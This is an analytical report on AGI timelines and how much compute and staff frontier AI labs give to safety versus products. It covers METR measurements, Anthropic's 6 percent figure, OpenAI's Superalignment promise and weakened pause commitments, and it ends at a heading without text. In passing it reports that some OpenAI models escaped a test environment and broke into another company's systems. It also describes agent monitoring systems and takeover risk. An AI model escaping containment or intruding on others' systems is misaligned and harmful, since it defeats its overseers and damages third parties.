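# Whether AGI timelines of a few years should change how much attention AI safety receives relative to product competition

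## What is being weighed, and how close is AGI thought to be?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about the full range of human cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and senior people at some of them expect it within a few years. The same companies compete to sell AI systems to businesses and the public by making them better, cheaper or available sooner. They also employ researchers who try to keep AI from causing serious harm. People inside and outside the industry disagree about whether AGI being near would be a reason to put more effort into that safety research at the expense of product competition.

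### One stock of chips and people

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Within a given month, a lab cannot add much staff or compute (computing power for training, studying and running AI models), so it has to divide what it has among three uses. It can serve paying customers. It can do capability research, which means training the next model or testing ideas for it. Or it can do safety work, which means research, testing, monitoring and security meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, up to and including an AI takeover, in which people permanently lose control to those systems.

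These categories overlap. Training a model to do what its user intended makes it a better product and, in most people's view, a safer one, so a lab could count the cost as either product or safety spending. Still, most of a lab's work can be assigned to one category. For example, a chip that is serving a chatbot is not available to train the next model.

Product competition is rivalry between companies for customers and revenue. It partly overlaps with the race to AGI, because a stronger model wins customers, and their money buys the compute to train a still stronger one. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), calls this loop a flywheel. By Todd's figures, the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing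 three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. A company that let its sales slip under those conditions would soon be able to afford fewer chips than its rivals.

But a company can win customers with a lower price or a better app without advancing the frontier, and it can advance the frontier without selling anything. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than those available to the public and run their models with far more compute than any outsider can.

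So a demand for more safety "relative to product competition" could mean taking chips and staff for safety either from the side of the company that serves customers or from capability research. In the first case, users wait longer or get fewer features, and revenue falls, but the next model may still arrive on time, at least until the smaller budget delays it. In the second, today's customers notice nothing, but the next model arrives later. The second option slows the approach of AGI directly and is closer to what people mean by pacing, which is deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI advances without necessarily stopping it.

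### The dates on offer

In AI, a timeline is a forecast of when AGI or some other capability will arrive. Useful timelines give probabilities over a range of dates and specify the capability, but many do neither.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses a scale that starts at "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. It ends at "full AGI", which covers the whole of human cognition, including devising a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* summarises an interview in which Legg gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. Legg has since become more confident. According to the news site Digg, on November 25, 2026, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028, then thirteen months away, at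 over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent.

Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and others and now runs it, expects AGI within two to three years, as The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. His definition matches Legg's full AGI, or comes close, so the two founders agree less than the headlines suggest. Hassabis's forecast points to late 2028 or 2029, while Legg's full AGI would arrive between 2030 and 2034 if he still believes in a gap of three to six years.

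OpenAI's date is more a target than a forecast. In September 2026 the company said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That target falls short of AGI, because a system that can do AI research may not be able to do the work of a lawyer or an architect. It may still matter more than AGI for what happens next, because AI systems would be doing the work of building better AI systems, and each improvement could speed up the next. The period that might follow is called takeoff, in which automated AI research drives AI from roughly human level to far beyond it. How fast takeoff would be is a separate question from when AGI will arrive, so someone can expect AGI soon and still expect a slow takeoff.

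Forecasts from outside the companies are later and vary more. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed them in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted the report, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. It defines AGI as systems that match or beat people at most economically valuable work across many fields. Prediction markets and models that extrapolate from compute trends have central estimates in the 2030s. In the largest recent survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

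Those two answers, 2047 and 2116, are sixty-nine years apart but come from the same survey. Some of the gap is reasonable, since full automation requires employers to deploy the machines once they exist. Some of it is probably noise, since Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. The survey is also old. Respondents answered in 2023, and the 2047 date was already thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey, while the 2116 date was forty-eight years earlier. Because the estimates were changing so quickly, 2047 may not reflect what experts think now.

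### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

Much of the argument for early dates rests on a single measurement, the time horizon, from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it to express AI capability in human terms. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing.

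The procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out, begins with people. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length, and for the rest it makes do with estimates. An AI agent then tries every task six times. Finally METR fits a logistic curve to the results. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the agent's chance of success P on a task that takes a person t hours is

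P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer and h is the time horizon. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half.

People often misread this result. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works; on tasks it completes, the agent is typically several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes. Of the tasks that take people between ninety minutes and three hours, it solved roughly a third every time, failed another third every time, and had inconsistent results on the rest.

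Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and put the best models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, at around 110 minutes. In METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models. They had to add harder tasks to measure horizons that long, because METR's old set was unreliable above 16 hours.

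Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by a little over three in a year, while doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by ten. At the newer pace, the 27-hour horizon, which is between three and four working days, would grow to nearly seven working weeks in a year. Sarma and colleagues list AI completing multiweek software projects on its own among the events that should make people with long timelines reconsider. On METR's tasks, the trend reaches two working weeks, at a 50% success rate, around the middle of 2027.

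In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always adds the same difficulty. He found that between about two minutes and thirty, extra length makes a task hardly any harder for an AI system, while beyond half an hour the usual assumption roughly holds. Some of the early growth in horizons was therefore easier to achieve, since going from three minutes to thirty was much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours. The recent growth has all been beyond half an hour, so it seems to be better evidence of progress, although the longest tasks also have the least human data behind them.

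A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, went after the human timings, which METR treats as exact. Allowing for failed attempts and small samples moved the doubling time by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves were shakier, and a systematic error in the timings could put them out by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That sounds bad. But at 3.6 months per doubling a factor of 2.3 is worth only a little over four months, so even a gross error in the level hardly changes the date at which the trend reaches a given length. (One bias the reanalysis could not test, stronger human testers on the harder tasks, might affect the doubling time itself.)

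The more serious doubt is whether the tasks represent real work. They are self-contained, their instructions are clear, and a computer can score them. The people METR times are like new hires who have never seen the project. METR says that most jobs are messier than this, and that AI performance drops substantially when graders judge the whole result rather than only whether it passes an automatic check.

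The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between benchmark results and real work, using data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon extrapolated from METR's chart is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI sees on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Thirty-three times is about five doublings, or eighteen months at METR's current pace. If real work trailed the benchmark by a constant eighteen months, the early forecasts would need to move back only by that much. Naam argues that the lag is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. Four months is a short period to judge from, but the change in this lag is a better guide to how near AGI is than another doubling on the benchmark.

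METR's own update supports this. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely cause is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for getting things right. This has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is much harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where nobody knows for a year whether the choice was good.

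### Is AI research already speeding itself up?

Task lengths are only indirect evidence about takeoff. METR looked more closely by working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's detailed account, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

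The published part of the case rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model capability from the research group Epoch AI. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

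METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers spoke of "signs of life". The data scientist Ben Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

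Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact non-public information, and did so for a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's stated reason was that the material could help other developers go faster, so rivalry between labs already limits what the public can learn about how near takeoff is. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how its compute is divided between capabilities and safety midway through the assessment. METR concedes that criticising redactions could lose it access to companies in future, and other evaluators who work by invitation may face the same pressure.

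Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, interpreted the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. METR was more guarded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judging that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but that those models had plausibly passed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based more on what it expects from future models and its overall rate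 of progress than on what it has seen from current models.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work of researchers, and Cotra shows why. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms, which get more out of each unit of compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate while total progress doubles, the algorithms must be improving at more than twice their old rate; allowing for uncertainty about the measured speed-up and AI's share in it, Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and compute for experiments. Suppose these matter equally, so that

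research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

If labour and compute count equally and compute stays fixed, doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. Faster work also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra arrives at a labour speed-up of roughly ten, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report. Her estimate depends heavily on the equal weighting. If labour counted for a third and compute for two thirds, doubling output would take eight times the labour and tripling it twenty-seven, before allowing for harder discoveries.

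If that feedback compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two claims that this extrapolation combines. Davidson moved strongly towards earlier dates for AI that can do all of AI research, but only moderately towards the claim that progress will then accelerate itself. That acceleration depends on a feedback loop in which better models supply more research labour, which adds to the total research effort and so yields better models. METR's findings suggest that the supply of labour responds strongly to better models, but they provide less evidence about whether extra labour stays useful when the chips for experiments run short. Davidson thinks a twofold speed-up without hitting that limit is enough to rule out the strongest versions of the objection that limited compute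 will prevent acceleration, but compute could still become the constraint later on.

A lab that expects AGI in 2028 followed by a slow takeoff can plan to spend years studying systems of about human ability. With a fast takeoff, it may have months. Two labs that agree on the date of AGI could therefore have very different amounts of time for safety work.

### How far to trust the forecasts

Forecasters have no track record on AGI itself, because nothing has happened yet that would settle their predictions, but they do have one on nearer-term AI developments. In October 2026, Todd scored eighteen months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on general forecasting questions) and the public did worst, underestimating progress. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were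 slightly too optimistic.

Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who is more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September. Specialists still guess low too. Mowshowitz records that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while METR's central estimate was two times.

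This is a reason to give the companies' dates more weight than an outsider's scepticism would suggest, but to expect AGI a little later than those dates. AI has improved fastest on things like mathematics benchmarks, and predicting those scores correctly does not make anyone right about the rest of human cognitive work. The revenue figures are harder to dismiss because they come from customers rather than a benchmark, but people pay for plenty of tools that are nowhere near general intelligence.

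Epoch AI's test of models on its own work shows that a model can score highly and still leave much undone. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks that Epoch's staff do, and people graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of an employee. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are about level on Epoch's own capabilities index. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Among the successes, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

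These are the faults we would least want in an automated AI researcher, and they match what METR saw when it asked for new evaluations. So the early dates depend on how quickly skill at checkable tasks turns into judgement, which nobody has measured well. If this happens quickly, Legg's 65 percent may prove about right. But if judgement needs a different kind of training, AI could keep astonishing mathematicians for years and still be unable to run a research group. The evidence doesn't settle the year, but it makes AGI within a few years a serious possibility that a lab would be reckless to leave out of its plans.

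A lab could not decide what to do from the date of AGI alone. Sarma and colleagues argue that a decision also depends on one's values, options, constraints and tolerance for risk, so two people can accept the same forecast and act differently. Some writers go further and deny that forecasts should set priorities at all. Imagine two executives who both accept Legg's 65 percent. One reasons that thirteen months is very little time and immediately moves engineers from the product to safety research. The other reasons that research begun now would not be finished in thirteen months, and that the company will do more good by staying ahead of rivals who care less about safety. They disagree about what competitors would do in the meantime and about leverage, which is the amount of good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be true.

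## How much of their effort do AI companies put into safety?

Both of those executives would need to know how much their company already spends on safety, as would any outsider who wants it to spend more. Most frontier labs have never published a figure. Anthropic has come closest, reporting in September 2026 how it had divided its research compute during one week in July.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

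Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that every frontier lab track how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and where its compute goes. Compute is included partly because outsiders could check it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

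Safety research used about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic devoted to AI research and development from July 13 to July 20. Anthropic calls this estimate conservative because it excludes work that makes a model both safer and more capable, as well as the separate compute that runs safety classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarises the rules for what counts as safety research in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

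The rule for classifying mixed work could greatly change the measured safety share. Suppose another 10 percent of the research compute went to projects that advance both safety and capabilities. Counting them as safety would raise the safety share from 6 to 16 percent with no change in the work itself. No rule can remove this problem because, as Westover and Sheffield (2026) concede in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, the boundary is too fuzzy for an exact classification.

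Anthropic also warns against treating the compute share as a measure of its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. A researcher who spends a month working out how a model might deceive its testers may use very few chips. Consistent with this, safety's share of the compute doubles to about 12 percent when Anthropic counts only the research and development that AI carries out. Safety researchers apparently use AI assistants more, relative to big training runs, than their colleagues do.

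The warning is fair, but the share would also be small if a lab's safety researchers wanted more chips and could not get them. The percentage alone does not show which is the case. It would help to know how many requests for compute the safety teams made and how many the company refused.

Compute figures include work done by AI but not by people, so they should become a better measure of effort as AI does more of the work. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

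The only public data so far cover one week at Anthropic, which collected them itself, and METR did not get to carry out its planned check of the split. Anthropic says it will give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls for all frontier companies to report regularly on how they use their compute, and for third-party auditors to check the reports.

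### What the accounts add

Anthropic's 6 percent covers only research, so it doesn't show how much of the company's compute goes to research. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.286 billion.

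In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Texas A&M University economist Li Gan (2026) calculates from a frontier lab's 2026 accounts that at most 27 percent of its compute spending went to serving paying customers. Applied to Anthropic's first-half total, that share is at most $2.4 billion, which leaves at least $6.5 billion for everything else. The corresponding maximum for 2025 was 38 percent. Both figures are upper limits, so the customers' actual share may not have fallen.

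The 73 percent that goes to "everything else" covers more than research. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. The 73 percent presumably also includes free use of Claude, employees' use of it for ordinary office work, and chips that are idle or awaiting installation.

The accounts may also miss some of the chips that serve customers, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to the labs' models through their own clouds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats it as debatable whether a lab's total should include these chips, because the lab earns a smaller share of the revenue and may be unable to move the chips to research. Leaving them out seems right when estimating how much a lab could shift into safety.

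Before the filing, Epoch AI had to rely on leaks reported by The Information, a technology news site, to split Anthropic's 2025 spending into research compute, other compute and a remainder. Anthropic's optimistic projections were for revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, which implies costs of about $9.7 billion. Epoch could not separate staff costs from the remainder, so this breakdown also does not show what the company pays its researchers.

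Epoch earlier estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with roughly $5 billion (about 70 percent) going to research and development and $2 billion to serving users. Most of the research money paid for experiments and other work rather than the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The estimate is old for this industry, and OpenAI has many more users now. Still, the evidence from both companies suggests that research uses more compute than serving customers does. A lab that wanted to move chips to safety work would therefore have more to draw on in capability research than in customer service capacity.

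### Why the percentages do not add up

In August 2026 OpenAI said that new monitoring for its riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of whatever it covers, and that it will not pass this on to customers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). That number looks much more generous than Anthropic's. OpenAI introduced the monitoring after some of its models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems.

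OpenAI and Anthropic have taken percentages of different things, so it would be a mistake to conclude that OpenAI devotes 20 percent of its compute to safety, or that it does three times as much as Anthropic.

| Figure | Percentage of what |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, safety research: about 6% | Compute for AI research and development, one week in July 2026 |
| Anthropic, safety research: about 12% | Compute for the research and development that AI carries out, same week |
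| Anthropic, paying customers: at most 27% | All spending on compute, first half of 2026 |
| OpenAI, monitoring: about 20% extra | Compute cost of the work under monitoring |

Monitoring OpenAI's riskiest work adds 2 percent to the company's total compute bill if that work takes a tenth of its compute, and 10 percent if it takes half.

Monitoring is also a running cost that rises with the amount of work to be monitored. It may catch a model misbehaving, but by itself it doesn't help researchers learn how to build better-behaved models. Anthropic's 6 percent figure is meant to measure research into building such models, and it excludes the compute for the company's classifiers. A lab could therefore do well on a measure of monitoring and badly on a measure of research, or the reverse.

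Converting Anthropic's 6 percent into a share of all its compute takes one multiplication and several assumptions. If R is the fraction of all compute that goes to research and development, then

safety research as a share of all compute = 0.06 × R

R cannot be more than 1, so safety gets at most 6 percent of the company's compute. We can narrow the range by assuming that the July week was typical, that the company divided its compute in July much as it had in the first half of the year, and that a dollar buys about as much compute for research as for customers. For a low estimate, we assume that paying customers take the full 27 percent and that free users, classifiers, office use and idle chips take another 20 percent. That leaves 53 percent for research, so safety gets 3.2 percent of the total. For a high estimate, we assume that paying customers take only 15 percent and research gets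 all the rest, so safety gets 5.1 percent.

So AI companies put around 3 to 5 percent of their effort into safety. The 20 percent and the 15 percent in those estimates are guesses, but other plausible guesses would not change the result much. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a made-up example of what a lab might disclose. In it, research takes 68 percent of all compute, and research that does little or nothing for capabilities takes 4 percent, which is within the 3 to 5 percent range. That 4 percent is 6 percent of research compute, the same as Anthropic's figure.

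Their sample also gives 4 percent of all compute to safeguard classifiers. This figure and the previous one are both shares of total compute, so they can be added, which brings safety's share of the hypothetical lab's compute to 8 percent. Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the company's actual share without knowing how much compute its classifiers use.

A few percent of a frontier lab's compute is worth a lot of money. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips and infrastructure between July and September 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion. If the July proportions still held, safety research would be using compute worth between $1.3 billion and $2 billion a year. Other research would be using nearly sixteen times as many chips, though some of it has safety benefits that are not included in the count.

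### OpenAI's promise of a fifth

OpenAI made the best-known commitment of this kind in July 2023, when it promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to a new Superalignment team. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. Alignment is the part of safety work that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The team had four years to work out how to do this for systems much smarter than people.

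The promise covered only a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured "to date" in July 2023, so it would amount to a smaller share of the company's compute as OpenAI acquired more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If its stock of compute grew at that rate, the promised amount would have shrunk to about 7 percent of the stock by mid-2024, 2 percent by mid-2025 and 0.7 percent by mid-2026. Counting compute that OpenAI had ordered by July 2023 but not yet received would make these percentages somewhat higher. The promise also didn't specify whether the team would get its compute evenly over the four years or mostly at the end.

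The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its members among other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

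A few days later, Fortune reported that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20 percent, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team. They said the company had repeatedly turned down requests for more chips, even though the team's allocation was far below that level.

Those accounts come mostly from people who had reason to be unhappy, and OpenAI has published no records that would settle the matter. But the people in charge of the research said they needed more compute and did not get it, which is evidence against the idea that safety's share is low because safety researchers don't need much. Outsiders could not check at the time because OpenAI had never said how it would measure the 20 percent or who would verify it.

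### Counting the people and the grants

Safety research requires people as well as compute, and their number is even harder to estimate. The most often quoted figure, given for example in the online wiki page *Safety Research & Resources*, is about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. A full-time equivalent is one person working full time, or several part-time workers whose hours add up to the same.

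The 1,100 matches a 2025 count by Stephen McAleese, who listed the organisations working on AI safety and estimated how many people at each did such work. About 600 were in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and governance. The total includes safety teams inside the labs, but McAleese had to guess their sizes because the labs rarely publish them. The count also misses any organisations McAleese had not heard of and academics who work on safety under another name. The total could easily be out by a few hundred.

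The number of safety researchers grew from 400 to 1,100 in three years, or about 40 percent a year. That is fast for a research field, but Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling every year. There is now far more AI for each safety researcher to deal with than in 2022, although researchers also have much better AI to help them.

Figures for funding are even less reliable. The wiki page puts safety funding at 0.0004 percent of world GDP, or roughly $440 million a year, and capability spending at 10,000 times that or more. Capability spending would then be at least $4.4 trillion a year. That is about 110 times Anthropic's annual compute bill and far more than the whole industry spends, so the ratio deserves no weight and the funding total deserves little.

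In early 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), then the largest private funder of AI safety, planned to give about $40 million for technical safety research over five months. Estimates of outside funding usually add up such announcements, so they miss private gifts and the labs' own spending on safety.

Even if $440 million is about right, Anthropic's safety compute alone, at the 3 to 5 percent estimated above, would cost roughly three to five times as much. A modest change in how one large lab divides its chips could therefore be worth more than a year of everyone else's grants. Outside researchers are still independent of the company whose models they study, and the labs cannot buy that independence for themselves.

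### What no percentage captures

Some of the most useful safety work uses very little compute. In August 2026 Anthropic's live monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about one in every 50,000. IT之家 reports that a separate system, which reviews the agents' work after they finish, flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and that about 50 of the most urgent go to a person. If Anthropic hired enough people to read 500 a week, its oversight might improve a great deal while its compute share stayed at 6 percent.

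A safety team also needs the power to act on what it finds. A small team that can stop a release may do more good than a large one that can only advise against it. Anthropic's governance is unusual in this respect. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. The company must also balance its shareholders' interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. But the board is far removed from daily decisions, so the trust's power over it doesn't show whose view prevails when a safety researcher and a product manager disagree just before a launch.

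The share of compute that a lab uses for safety research also doesn't measure the quality of that research. A lab could raise the share by running the same evaluations twice. The share would fall if its researchers found a way to test a model with a tenth of the compute, even though the lab would be safer.

Comparisons between labs are mostly impossible. OpenAI has published the cost of its monitoring but not the share of its compute that goes to safety research, and Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX have published nothing comparable to Anthropic's figure. Even if they did, a lab that counted mixed work as safety could report 16 percent for the same projects that Anthropic would report as 6 percent. Anthropic acknowledges that comparisons would require a common method and independent checks. Until those exist, a lab that publishes a low number risks criticism that rivals can avoid by disclosing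 less.

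## What have companies done when safety and a release date conflicted?

We have to look at particular past decisions to learn whether companies delay a planned launch when the safety team wants another month, because budgets don't show this. The record of those decisions is patchy. Nearly all of it concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, and it comes either from unhappy staff or from the companies' own announcements.

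### Shorter tests at OpenAI

Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team that never got its promised fifth of the compute, resigned in May 2024. On May 17, four days after the company unveiled GPT-4o, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, and that it should spend far more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models. He did not accuse OpenAI of releasing something dangerous. Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied for himself and Altman that OpenAI did not yet know when future models would reach its safety bar, and that it was fine if this delayed releases.

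Two months later the Washington Post reported employees' claims that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet its May launch date, and had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The tests rated GPT-4o a medium risk at most, so the rushed testing probably did not miss a catastrophic ability.

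The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI now normally gave staff and outside testers days to examine a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. Its sources were eight people familiar with the testing. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient, and its head of safety systems said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

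That answer is partly right. A script can run tests in an afternoon that once took a team weeks, so a few days of testing in 2025 may have covered more than the same number of days in 2023. But automated tests check for problems that somebody has already thought of. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. A tester would find such abilities within a week only by luck.

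### Promises with a way out

Four days after that report, OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for handling dangerous models. The policy sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for abilities such as hacking. Under the policy, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before it deploys a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

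OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced that the new version of the framework also contained a clause about rivals. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, which in practice means lowering them. It must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

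OpenAI reasoned that a rival's unsafe release raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI can achieve by holding back. This makes much more sense for misuse than for loss of control, but the clause does not distinguish between them. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will go to whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so strict safeguards on another model do little to stop them. But if one company's AI agents escape from their test environment, an escape by a second company's agents still adds to the danger.

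In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. Such commitments became common, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the usual parts of a company's policy. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not have helped anyone, and that with AI advancing so fast it made no sense for the company to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. The company thought that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development.

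According to Time, Anthropic promises in the new policy to disclose more and to at least match its competitors' safety efforts. Under the policy, it would still delay development if its leaders think both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The first condition is hard to meet in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest.

In October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the change in a list of Anthropic's failings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied at length and defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints and summarises his reply. A promise to stop is useful mainly because it removes flexibility when the company would most like to have it, although a company does need to correct badly written rules.

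Both companies cited rivals' behaviour as their reason for leaving themselves a way out. Kaplan also cited the speed of progress, so in this case the sense that powerful AI was near helped weaken a safety commitment.

### OpenAI stops training, twice

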